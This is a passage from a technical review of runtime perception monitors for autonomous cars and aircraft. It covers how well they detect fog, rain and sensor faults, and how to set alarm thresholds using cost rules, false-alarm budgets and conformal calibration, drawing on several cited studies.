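| Frame | 30 of 71,600 (0.04%) | 110 of 400 (28%) |
| Episode | 2 of 8 hazard-free runs (25%) | 3 of 4 hazardous runs (75%) |
| Hour | 5 in two hours (2.5 an hour) | 3 in two hours (1.5 an hour) |

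In operation, this monitor would stop the aircraft needlessly every 24 minutes and fail to prevent three out of four departures, even though it looks good when errors are counted by frame. The hourly false-alarm rate is easier to compare between tests than the share of hazard-free runs with a false alarm, which depends on how long the runs are. For misses, the episode is a better unit than the hour, because the number of misses per hour depends on how many hazards the team chose to include.

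A 3-of-5 vote would remove the three single-frame alarms and reduce false alarms from 2.5 to 1 an hour, but the per-frame false-alarm rate would fall only from 0.042% to 0.038%. The remaining alarms would start 0.2 seconds later, and the one timely alarm would still come 1.8 seconds before its deadline.

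## How well do monitors cope with weather, lighting and sensor faults?

The best recent monitors detect large changes in camera images almost perfectly, such as a switch from German to Indian streets. They do much worse on mild shifts such as light fog or rain. A monitor can miss a mild shift that makes the perception network unreliable, or raise an alarm at an obvious shift that doesn't degrade its output. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so it can't fix both errors if the score measures only how unusual an image looks.

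### Why mild shifts are hard to detect

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, measured how fog affects a monitor and the two networks it would protect, which label each pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The team trained the networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street images without bad weather. The monitor fits a statistical model to one network's internal features on the training images and flags any image whose features are improbable under that model. The team added artificial fog of three densities to test images.

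| Fog | Approximate visibility | AUROC | Foggy images detected at a 5% false-positive rate | Accuracy of the two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 600 metres | 0.678 | 16% | 75.8%, 58.8% |
| Medium | 300 metres | 0.872 | About 50% | 73.6%, 56.2% |
| Dense | 150 metres | 0.985 | 92% | 68.5%, 51.9% |

Accuracy here is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. The detection rates are estimates from the AUROC, assuming that the scores of clear and foggy images follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, light fog shifts the average score by only about 0.65 standard deviations, so a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the lightly foggy images would also flag about 84% of the clear ones.

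Failing to detect the light fog does little harm in this test, because the networks still work well in it. Schmidt and colleagues report that better detection correlates closely with greater damage to the networks' performance. But they calculated that correlation from three densities of one kind of fog, so this doesn't show that it holds across different kinds of shift.

The same monitor had an AUROC of 0.999 on ACDC, a collection of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. It scored just as well on A2D2, which the team chose as an example of a minor change of setting, so the ACDC result doesn't prove that it recognises bad weather. A different camera or city may be enough to trigger the monitor.

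### Should a monitor react to rain at all?

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that changes of weather and lighting range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that nobody should expect a perception network to cope with such artefacts. It is replying to researchers who argue that networks should cope with every change of this kind and that monitors should look only for new kinds of object.

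Which conditions should trigger an alarm depends on the driving network. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested driving networks in closed loop while changing the season, weather, time of day, type of road and surrounding traffic. With three simultaneous changes, networks that used features from large pre-trained vision models still succeeded in more than 85% of runs, while all the networks without such features fell below 50%. The study included no monitor, but one that stopped the car after any three such changes would usually be right for the networks without these features and usually wrong for those with them. Upgrading the driving network can therefore turn correct alarms into false ones, even if the monitor stays the same.

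### A runway detector with clear and corrupted images

The runway study by Dario and colleagues shows both failures in one experiment. They count an image as an error if their network misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't closely match it. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20% of 2,212 uncorrupted test images of 79 runways it had not seen in training.

They tested three monitors: one for the permitted landing cone, one for four simple image properties such as brightness, and one for the network's internal features. Dividing their scores by the numbers of wrong and correct results gives these rates:

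| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Landing cone | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors barely beat random rejection, which would give equal figures in both columns. The three together caught about half the errors, but about three quarters of the images they rejected were ones the network had got right, and these needless rejections amounted to 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because their separate gains nearly add up. However, three monitors with these detection rates and unrelated alarms would have caught about 51% of errors, so the result doesn't show that each one specialises in different errors.

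The researchers then applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths and tested the two monitors that depend on the image. The following results are for the image-property monitor, as shares of all images:

| Images | Network wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2% | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
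| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 19.9% | 6.2% | 58.7% |
| Brightening, mild | 28.1% | 23.8% | 4.3% | 57.2% |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% |
| Out-of-focus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% |

Medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the network's errors, but the monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without the blur. A likely reason is that this blur scrambles neighbouring pixels without much changing the four properties the monitor measures. Adding the internal-feature monitor raised the share of errors caught from 16% to only 29%.

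Medium fog raised the network's error rate by only 6 percentage points, but the monitor rejected 79% of the images. It rejected wrong and correct results at nearly the same rate, so it detected the fog, but its rejections gave almost no indication of which images the network would get wrong. Mild Gaussian noise, a random grain like that from a poor sensor, made the monitor reject nearly every image, although the network was still right on 68% of them.

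Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable in conditions such as severe noise and fog because these are rare. That is plausible for severe noise, which suggests a faulty camera, but less convincing for fog at an airport where fog is common. Their operational design domain excludes fog, so an alarm in fog is correct if the monitor is meant to detect departures from that domain, but often false if it is meant to detect perception errors.

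Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The internal-feature monitor caught only 6% of these errors and rejected 46% of the correct results. This monitor checks the features of each box the network draws, so it probably has nothing to check when the network finds no runway.

These results all come from single images. They don't measure how often an aircraft would go around needlessly, because nothing in the experiment responded to an alarm. On a real approach, fog would probably cause a long run of rejections, while isolated rejections in clear weather might only make the system wait for the next image.

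### Tests on real rain, fog, snow and darkness

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison by condition. A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a broad range of images for many possible uses. The team used four of these models to turn each camera image into a list of numbers. They then fitted several kinds of density model to the numbers from normal driving. An image triggers an alarm if its numbers fall in a region of low density.

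The table shows the share of shifted images that the monitor accepted as normal, at a threshold where 5% of normal images caused an alarm. It covers one version each of Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in words, CLIP, which matches images to text, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. All three use the same kind of density model.

| Condition | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
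|---|---|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 88% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 70% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% | 80% |
| Artificial rain on the lens | 0% | 4% | 37% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 59% |
| Real darkness | 2% | 23% | 39% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 67% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 38% |
| Indian streets | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three monitors flagged every image of Indian streets, which combine unfamiliar objects with a different setting. In light fog, they missed between about a third and nine tenths of the images. The choice of model matters greatly in intermediate conditions, but even the best one also missed about a third of the images in real rain.

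We can judge whether these misses and alarms matter only if we know how much each condition harms perception. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five object detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on ACDC, also the source of Keser and colleagues' real-weather images. It measured the relative loss in average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

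| Condition | Average over four types of object | Cars | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 0–11% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 6–15% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 0–0.5% | 1–11% |
| Night | 50–63% | 22–34% | 35–49% |

False alarms and misses both seem to occur on real images. The monitor based on Grounding DINO would raise an alarm on 92% of the foggy images, although fog barely reduced the detectors' average accuracy. It would accept 35% of the rainy images, although rain reduced that accuracy by about a fifth to a third. The monitor works well on night images, which are unusual and also reduce the detectors' accuracy.

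The comparison is rough because the monitor and the detectors were trained on different images. The averages also hide differences between kinds of object. Detection of people got about 10% worse in fog, so some caution is justified there for a car that has to stop for pedestrians. The night-time average gives buses and trucks the same weight as cars and people, although the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Mahin and colleagues had no clear-weather images from ACDC, so part of any loss may come from different cameras and roads.

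### Why a detector's confidence may not reveal the problem

Mahin and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor can miss bad weather or darkness if it relies on the detector's own confidence. At night, their smallest detector found 25% of the people in the images, compared with 45% in clear daytime images. Yet its confidence matched its accuracy slightly better at night, with an average error of 1.4 percentage points instead of 1.6. This measure covers only the objects that the detector reports. A pedestrian it overlooks has no confidence score, so a monitor that checks scores may not flag a problem.

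The operator could make the detector report objects on weaker evidence in bad conditions, but this can add many false reports. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a detector's threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, it missed 28–36%. Restoring the 20% limit required thresholds so low that the detector reported 43 to 117 false objects per image. On a second dataset, of real traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand, meeting the same limit produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false objects per image.

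These are the detector's errors, not a monitor's false alarms, but a car that braked for even a small share of 43 false objects could hardly drive. The method also requires knowing the current weather, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera alone.

### Artificial filters compared with real weather

Artificial weather is convenient because a team can add it gradually to the same labeled image and measure exactly what changes. However, the results can overstate or understate how well a monitor handles real weather. For example, Keser and colleagues' best monitor caught every image with artificial rain but missed 35% of those with real rain. They explain that the artificial rain puts visible drops on the lens, while the real images show rain only in the surroundings.

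The CLIP-based monitor often detected real conditions more reliably than artificial ones. It missed 67% of images with light artificial fog and 47% with artificial flare, but only 4% in real fog and 3% in real snow. The real fog may have been denser, or the monitor may have reacted to something else in the scene. According to the preprint of their paper, Keser and colleagues included ACDC's clear-weather images among the normal ones. If so, the monitor could not succeed just by recognising that an image came from ACDC, so its result is stronger evidence about weather detection than Schmidt and colleagues' AUROC of 0.999.

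A sound test would find the filter strength at which the network or the monitor begins to fail, then check the result on real images. These images should come from the same cameras and roads in good and bad weather. Otherwise, the test can't separate the effect of rain from that of a new location.

### Do newer detectors narrow the gap?

Newer detectors improve on many older ones, though not only because they use pre-trained foundation models. Keser and colleagues ran seven older methods on a street-scene network. In dense artificial fog, six had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.69, while the monitor based on Grounding DINO reached 1.00 after rounding. The seventh older method, GradNorm, reached 0.98 without a foundation model. It uses gradients, which describe how the network's output would respond to changes in its weights.

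An ordinary network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, also did well in the fog with the same kind of density model, reaching an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.86 for a CLIP network of similar design. Much of the improvement on weather therefore seems to come from modelling the features of normal images. The foundation models had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar objects. When the team inserted artificial objects into normal scenes, GradNorm's AUROC fell to 0.45, while Grounding DINO's monitor reached 0.99.

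Feature-based methods also did well in tests of nine common detectors on simulated and real driving images, with three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks. Those that measure distance from the training images in feature space were the most accurate and consistent, and density-based ones came close. Results varied more for detectors that rebuild the image, as autoencoders do, and for those based on generative adversarial networks (image generators trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated). But distance-based methods don't always work well. In Keser and colleagues' test, a nearest-neighbour method on the street-scene network had an AUROC of only 0.57 in dense fog, while Schmidt and colleagues' nearest-neighbour monitor almost perfectly separated ACDC from Cityscapes. The choice of features probably explains some of the difference.

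Averaging a network's uncertainty over the whole image worked especially badly. With one of Schmidt and colleagues' networks, the AUROC for telling Indian streets from German ones was 0.095, so the network was usually more uncertain about the German images, even though it had trained on German streets.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, designed a monitor to ignore unfamiliar content and react only to image quality. They train a small network to give similar features to different photographs damaged in the same way, and to separate images with different damage. The monitor then measures how far an image's features lie from the average for clean images. This should reduce alarms on clear images of new places, and they report good separation on both artificial corruption and natural weather. But the monitor still detects damage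 to the image, so a harmless haze can trigger an alarm. They also warn that a new camera may require a new threshold.

### Estimating errors instead of strangeness

How much an image differs from the training data only weakly predicts error, even with the best features. Keser and colleagues ran street-scene networks on Indian images and discarded the images least like the training data. Keeping only the most familiar quarter raised one network's accuracy from 43.6% to 49.4%, but a monitor that achieved this in operation would reject three images out of four.

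A more direct approach is to predict how the detector will behave. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) damaged labeled photographs in 17 ways and measured how many people a fixed detector found, and how many false detections it made, at each confidence threshold. They then trained a small network to predict these results from the detector's internal features for a single image.

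Appearance is a poor guide to how damage affects the detector. Knowing whether two kinds of damage belonged to the same family, such as blur or noise, predicted whether they affected the detector similarly only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The trained network's predicted precision-recall curves were off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for a method that always predicted average behaviour.

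Becker and colleagues used the predictions to choose a confidence threshold for each image, which raised the detector's F1 score, a balance of precision and recall, only slightly, from 0.641 to 0.660. The best possible threshold for each kind of damage would have given 0.662, so the method achieved nearly all of the available improvement. A monitor could instead use the predictions to, for instance, raise an alarm when the expected miss rate becomes too high. The team tested only artificial damage, so the method's value in real rain or darkness remains unknown.

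### Sensor faults

Schmidt and colleagues tested their monitor on camera faults that affect the whole image or only a small part of it. The monitor became steadily better at detecting random noise as the noise increased. To imitate dead pixels, they placed a white box in each image. The monitor detected every box larger than about 12% of the image but was unreliable for boxes smaller than 0.7%.

The smaller size matters on the road because 0.7% of a Cityscapes image is a square of about 120 by 120 pixels, enough to hide a pedestrian 40 metres away. The monitor averages features over the whole image, so a small fault has little influence on its score even if it covers the only object that matters. Conversely, a single altered pixel, which an ageing sensor might produce, can noticeably change the results of some detectors of unfamiliar images. A direct check for pixels that never change would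 catch many such faults without judging whether the scene looks unusual.

### Unfamiliar objects in bad weather

Weather can also weaken a monitor designed to detect something other than weather. Schmidt and colleagues added fog to images of small obstacles on the road and tested two networks that mark unfamiliar objects. To find 95% of the obstacle pixels, one network had to flag 26% of normal pixels in clear images and 45% in light fog. The other flagged about 16% in both conditions. A false-alarm rate measured in clear weather may therefore not hold in fog, though a better network can avoid the increase.

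Some methods adapt as they run, such as the one in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), which keeps adjusting how it separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 when the two groups had different kinds of corruption. But when the familiar images were heavily corrupted and the unfamiliar ones less so, the AUROC fell to about 0.003, so the method ranked nearly every pair of familiar and unfamiliar images the wrong way round. The paper describes such a mismatch as unlikely, because one camera normally sees everything under the same conditions. That is mostly true, but fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so the mismatch could arise within a single scene if a monitor scores objects separately.

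### Single frames and gradual onset

Weather usually lasts for many frames, so a monitor can combine weak evidence from them. In light fog, Schmidt and colleagues' monitor would catch about 16% of single images at a 5% false-positive rate. Under the same assumptions, averaging the scores of 30 independent images would raise the detection rate to about 97%. But consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so the car might need to drive past many different scenes before the monitor reached that rate.

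Averaging also can't remove a consistent error. When Becker, Weiss and Hübner combined 32 images with the same kind of damage, the average error of their predicted curves fell from 0.053 to 0.044. Using all the available images barely reduced the error further.

Hodge and colleagues call for monitors that detect both sudden changes and slow, subtle ones. A slow change is hard to detect if the monitor compares the present only with the recent past. Suppose fog thickens steadily over 20 minutes and raises the monitor's average score by three standard deviations. A monitor that compares each minute with the one before measures a change of only 0.15 standard deviations. One that compares the current score with scores from clear training images measures a change of 1.5 after ten minutes. The second monitor is better at detecting slow fog, but it may also raise false alarms for as long as the car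 drives in a harmless new setting.

Guo and Su use a running total, which can accumulate differences too small to notice in any single frame. But they subtract an allowance at each step, so the total doesn't build up if the average difference is smaller than the allowance. They tested the method on small artificial changes to vehicle tracks, so their results don't show how it handles slowly worsening weather.

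Late alarms are also harder to identify when conditions worsen gradually. In Sinha and colleagues' taxiing simulation, rain began at a known moment and degraded the estimates at once, but thickening fog has no such moment. If testers measure the delay from the first trace of fog, even a useful alarm may look very late, while an alarm at the first trace may stop the aircraft long before its perception becomes unsafe. For a safety monitor, testers should measure the delay from when the position error first exceeds its limit, which requires a reference measurement of the aircraft's true position throughout the test.

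## Where should the alarm threshold be set when hazards are rare?

When hazards are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is very accurate. Suppose a monitor scores one-second windows of sensor data, and one window in 100,000 is hazardous. It detects 99% of the hazardous windows and raises an alarm in 1% of the others. In ten million windows, it detects 99 of the 100 hazardous ones and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in collision warnings for drivers, where collisions are so uncommon that few alarms precede a real one, even if the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

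Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more hazards. If the scores of harmless and hazardous windows follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold high enough for half of this monitor's alarms to be correct would make it miss about 39% of hazards.

### The minimum-cost rule

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Four quantities matter:

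- p, the share of windows that are hazardous
- C, the cost of a false alarm
- B, the harm that a timely alarm prevents, on average
- L, the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often a given score occurs in hazardous windows than in harmless ones

Let q be the probability that a window is hazardous, given its score. An alarm saves qB on average and costs (1 − q)C, so it is worthwhile when q / (1 − q) is greater than C / B. By Bayes' rule, q / (1 − q) equals L × p / (1 − p). Combining the two gives the rule:

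raise an alarm when L > (1 − p) / p × C / B

The monitor should raise an alarm only when the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against a hazard multiplied by the ratio of the harm a false alarm causes to the harm a timely alarm prevents.

B is usually smaller than the full harm of an accident. If the fallback averts only half of the accidents, B is half as large. If the alarm comes too late to help, B is zero, and the alarm isn't worthwhile even when the hazard is certain. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) uses a simpler version with one penalty for each missed collision and another for each false alarm. If a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, its rule raises an alarm when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 11.

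*Removable Defects* (2026) traces the rule to Chow's 1957 and 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer. It concludes that engineers should be able to change the threshold whenever the stakes change. It also warns that a threshold on a network's own confidence may not be the best rule, which is a reason to use a separate detector.

### Working the rule with numbers

Suppose that preventing a hazard is worth 10,000 needless stops and that one window in 100,000 is hazardous. The monitor should then raise an alarm only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 99,999 / 10,000, or about 10. The table shows the results for the bell-curve monitor, first with these inputs and then with one input changed at a time.

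| Change | Required likelihood ratio | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.24% | 3.4% |
| Hazards ten times as common | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Hazards ten times as rare | 100 | 0.046% | 9.1% |
| Fallback prevents half as much harm | 20 | 0.15% | 4.6% |
| False alarm costs 100 times as much | 1,000 | 0.007% | 20% |

Over 10 million windows, the false alarms and misses at the first row's threshold do as much harm as about 57,000 needless stops. The harm is equivalent to about 110,000 needless stops at the original threshold, which has a 1% false-positive rate and a 1% miss rate, and to 1 million with no monitor.

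Teams rarely know how common hazards are, but the rule still works fairly well when their estimate is moderately wrong. If hazards are ten times as common as the team assumed, its threshold leads to about 1.8 times the expected loss of the best threshold. If they are one-tenth as common, the ratio is about 2. In both cases, the expected loss is still much lower with the monitor than without one.

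The estimated probabilities can also be wrong. Taylor and colleagues apply the rule to an object detector. They keep a detection if its estimated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false detections they would accept to avoid one miss. With λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. In real fog, about 17% of the detections near that cut-off were real. The estimates were too low by almost half, so the rule would have discarded some detections worth keeping.

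*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows how much the best threshold depends on the penalty for an error relative to the penalty for deferring. Its robot acts on a prediction if the uncertainty is below the threshold and otherwise defers. When the error penalty is relatively small, the best threshold is 1.0, which accepts every prediction. When it is 20 times the deferral penalty, the best threshold falls to 0.236. The calculation gives every deferral the same penalty and leaves out failures of the fallback, so it would suit a machine that can safely wait better than one that has to stop in traffic.

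### When the cheapest choice is no alarm

Sometimes no score has a high enough likelihood ratio to justify an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds for their robot monitors by minimising the cost of intervention on validation runs. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new runs. In the two main test conditions, where the robot's normal controller was strong, they couldn't show that any monitor cost less than never intervening. Changing the response to the same alarms improved the results, but not enough to change this finding. A team should therefore compare every candidate threshold with switching the monitor off.

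The comparison also has to take place in closed loop, because the threshold affects which situations the machine meets. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system with a verifier that scores each proposed manoeuvre, rejects those below a threshold and triggers a recovery. It reports results for several thresholds on 34 simulated routes, given here with collisions converted to whole numbers:

| Threshold | Time steps with a rejection | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time | Routes completed successfully |
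|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 0.40 | 0.7% | 4 | 2 | 85% |
| 0.43 | 1.1% | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.45 | 1.0% | 5 | 2 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 4.2% | 1 | 8 | 76% |

On a stored dataset, a stricter threshold always rejects at least as many manoeuvres as a looser one. In this closed-loop test, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.40 made it stricter but cut rejections by more than half, possibly because early rejections kept the car out of situations that would have led to many more.

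The strictest threshold in the table had the fewest collisions but four times as many timeouts as the middle three. The system uses 0.43, which had only two or three fewer collisions than 0.40 and 0.45, a difference that could easily be chance. The results support a threshold somewhere in the middle, but not 0.43 specifically.

### Three policies

Many teams can't agree on a price for an accident, so they limit one kind of error instead. A false-alarm budget is the number of false alarms that the operation can tolerate per hour, trip or flight. A team can choose the threshold with the fewest misses within that budget, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. Alternatively, it can limit the miss rate and accept however many false alarms result. For the bell-curve monitor, treating the one-second windows as independent, the policies give very different thresholds:

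| Policy | Chosen limit or cost | False alarms per hour | Miss rate | Needless stops accepted per prevented hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least expected cost | One hazard is worth 10,000 needless stops | 8.6 | 3.4% | 10,000 |
| Fewest misses within a budget | One false alarm in ten hours | 0.1 | 27% | 36 |
| Fewest false alarms within a miss limit | 1% of hazards missed | 36 | 1% | 100,000 |

The last column shows how many needless stops a prevented hazard must be worth for the minimum-cost rule to choose the same threshold. Here, a limit of one false alarm in ten hours implies that a prevented hazard is worth only 36 needless stops. Calculating this figure is a useful check on any limit. If it looks absurdly low, the remedy may be a better monitor or a less disruptive fallback rather than a higher limit, because passengers and other road users may not tolerate more stops.

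The least-cost policy allows 8.6 false alarms an hour because it counts every needless stop as equally harmful, but the tenth stop on a trip may do more harm than the first. Repeated stops may lead passengers to abandon the service and operators to ignore alarms.

*Evidence of Absence* (2026) shows that a small false-alarm budget per decision can still allow a high hourly rate. With a Neyman–Pearson budget of 2%, its system for hearing approaching vehicles hidden from view detected 88% of them, on average 1.7 seconds before they came into view, but raised 107 false alarms per hazard-free hour. An earlier classifier detected every hidden vehicle but raised 350 false alarms an hour, and a version that waited for sustained evidence detected 88% with 185 an hour. The hourly figures come from only about six minutes of hazard-free recording, so the 95% interval for the 107 runs from 19 to 214.

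A miss limit can also be impossible to meet. Taylor and colleagues found that 11–18% of objects had no matching detection even at the lowest score their detector reports, so no threshold could reduce misses below that level. They plan to use the cost rule unless it would exceed a stated miss limit, in which case the limit would set the threshold. This would prevent excessive misses when the cost rule gives them too little weight, but it would not limit false alarms.

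Researchers often avoid the choice by maximising the F1 score. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) offers this option alongside a threshold that guarantees high recall. Maximising F1 also implies a number of false detections to accept for each miss avoided. If the detector's probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off is half of the highest achievable F1. In Taylor and colleagues' data, this meant accepting about 1.8 false detections to avoid one miss. If the highest achievable F1 were 0.1, as it could be with rare hazards, it would mean accepting 19. This number depends on how well the detector performs on the test data, not on the harm an error causes.

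### Why normal data control only false alarms

Recordings of normal operation are plentiful, so many teams set thresholds from them alone. Grewal and colleagues did this in the Udacity simulator, and Ayerdi and colleagues did it with their rover. These recordings show how often a monitor's scores exceed a threshold when there is no hazard, but not what the scores would be when there is one.

Suppose a monitor gives every run a random score, and a team sets its threshold so that 5% of normal runs raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate on new runs will then be about 5%. But the monitor will also raise an alarm in only 5% of hazardous runs, and the team can't discover from normal data that it misses the other 95%.

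*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) refines this method for robots. Failure scores tend to change during a task, so a fixed threshold could be too strict at one point and too lax at another. The method therefore uses successful runs to set a separate threshold for each moment. If new runs resemble those used for calibration, the share of successful runs with any false alarm stays within a chosen limit, but this guarantee doesn't cover failed runs.

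The size of the gap varies between applications. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) includes a model that predicts when drivers will disengage automated driving, with thresholds set using uneventful driving. With a 2% false-alarm target, the model raised false alarms in 2.3% of new uneventful windows. But it detected only 102 of 308 disengagements (33%), and only 61 (20%) at least a second early.

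To limit misses, a team needs examples of the condition it wants to detect, which can be hard to obtain when that condition is rare or dangerous.

### Calibrating on perception faults

Conformal prediction methods turn almost any score into a guarantee on the error rate by ranking a new score among earlier ones. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) applies them to perception tasks such as reading traffic signs. Its monitor lists all the labels that are plausible for an image at a chosen error rate, and raises an alarm if there is more than one. The guarantee assumes that inputs are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, which is unrealistic for consecutive camera images.

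Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem in their taxiing simulation by taking only one score from each run. They call any error beyond the 1.3-metre or 7-degree limit a perception fault. The calibration works as follows:

1. Record a set of runs in the conditions where the aircraft will operate, with the true position known. Brake at the first perception fault, so that the aircraft stays safe.
2. From each run with a fault, keep the monitor's score at the first faulty step. Discard the other runs.
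3. In operation, compare each new score with the stored ones. Raise an alarm unless the new score ranks among the very lowest.

Suppose a team has stored one score from each of 99 faulty runs and accepts a 4% risk of missing a fault. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a new score is at least as high as the fourth-lowest stored score. If the next fault comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps below, between and above the stored scores. Four of these gaps lie below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 4%.

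The general bound is:

miss rate ≤ chosen risk + 1 / (number of faulty runs + 1) + distribution shift

The middle term accounts for rounding, because the chosen risk may not correspond to a whole number of gaps. The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the calibration and operating distributions. If that distance were 10 percentage points, a 5% bound would become 15%.

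Using the first fault also accounts for repeated checks. The monitor compares scores with the threshold at every step, but an alarm before the fault can only turn a miss into a detection, so it is enough to bound the probability that the monitor raises no alarm at the first faulty step.

### Why 5% needs at least 20 faulty runs

The lowest stored score is the highest threshold that could have detected every fault in the calibration set. With n faulty runs, the next fault scores below it with probability 1/(n + 1). With 19 faulty runs, this probability is exactly 5%, so a 5% bound on missed faults leaves a chosen risk of zero, and the method raises an alarm at every step. With 20, the probability is 4.8%, and the monitor can withhold the alarm when a score is below all the stored ones. A 1% bound needs at least 100 faulty runs, and a 0.1% bound needs at least 1,000.

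These are minimums, and the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. If the team sets the threshold at the lowest score among 20 faulty runs, there is still a 36% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. If that lowest score happens to be unusually high, the threshold will be too high and the monitor will miss too many faults, but the team can't tell this from those runs alone.

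### The taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues used 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs. Each run began in clear weather, with a one-in-three chance that conditions would deteriorate after 13 to 19 seconds. The seven kinds of deterioration included darkness, motion blur, rain and snow, each at a random strength. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every risk level they tried. At a total risk of 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft that had no perception fault.

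In a test of the complete system at a total risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would otherwise have left the runway.

Only about 33 of the 100 calibration runs would have had bad weather, and mild weather may not always have caused a fault. With 20 to 39 faulty runs, the method sets the threshold for a 5% risk at the lowest fault score, so one unusual run could determine the result. Even so, the experiment shows that the method needs much less data than the 40,000 images used to train the perception network.

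The monitor raised few false alarms because its score, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, happened to separate faulty images from normal ones well. The bound on misses would hold even for random scores, but the monitor would then raise an alarm at almost every step. Calibration on normal data instead limits false alarms and leaves misses uncontrolled.

As faults become rarer, a smaller share of alarms is correct, though the miss bound stays the same because it applies only to runs with a fault. Suppose the monitor detects 95% of faults and needlessly stops 0.5% of fault-free runs. If 30% of runs have a fault, about 99% of its alarms are correct. If one run in 1,000 has a fault, only about 16% are correct.

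The distribution-shift term is the main weakness because, as Sinha and colleagues note, nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. The experiment made it zero by drawing calibration and test runs from the same mix of weather. A monitor calibrated on rain and snow has no such guarantee for low sun or a dirty lens. The method is therefore better suited to a known new setting, such as another airport where a team can make trial runs, than to wholly unexpected conditions.

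### Tuning a detector and its monitor together

The best alarm threshold also depends on the perception network's own threshold, since a more sensitive network leaves fewer hazards for the monitor to catch. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) tunes both thresholds together. Its simulated car brakes if an object detector finds an obstacle or if a monitor finds the image unfamiliar because of rain. Both networks share one small processor and must finish within 250 milliseconds for their results to be usable. A larger input image can make either network more accurate but also slower.

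They minimised a weighted risk:

risk = 3 × P(obstacle present, no braking) + 1 × P(no obstacle, braking)

The weights reflect the judgement that a missed obstacle can cause a head-on collision, while needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. The best system without a monitor had a risk of 0.634, and the best combined system had 0.210. The paper calls this a 42.3% reduction, but 0.423 is the absolute reduction. The relative reduction is about 67%.

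The best settings for the object detector changed once the monitor was present. The best input width fell from 192 to 160 pixels, which freed processing time, and the best confidence threshold fell from 0.20 to 0.14. This supports tuning the two together, because a team that added a monitor to the original detector would have missed this combination.

The final risk is still high for a car. Yuhas and Easwaran report that needless braking accounts for most of it, which implies that the system brakes needlessly in more than 10% of all images. At four images a second, that is at least one needless braking decision every 2.4 seconds on average. These decisions would probably come in clusters, but the car could still hardly drive normally.

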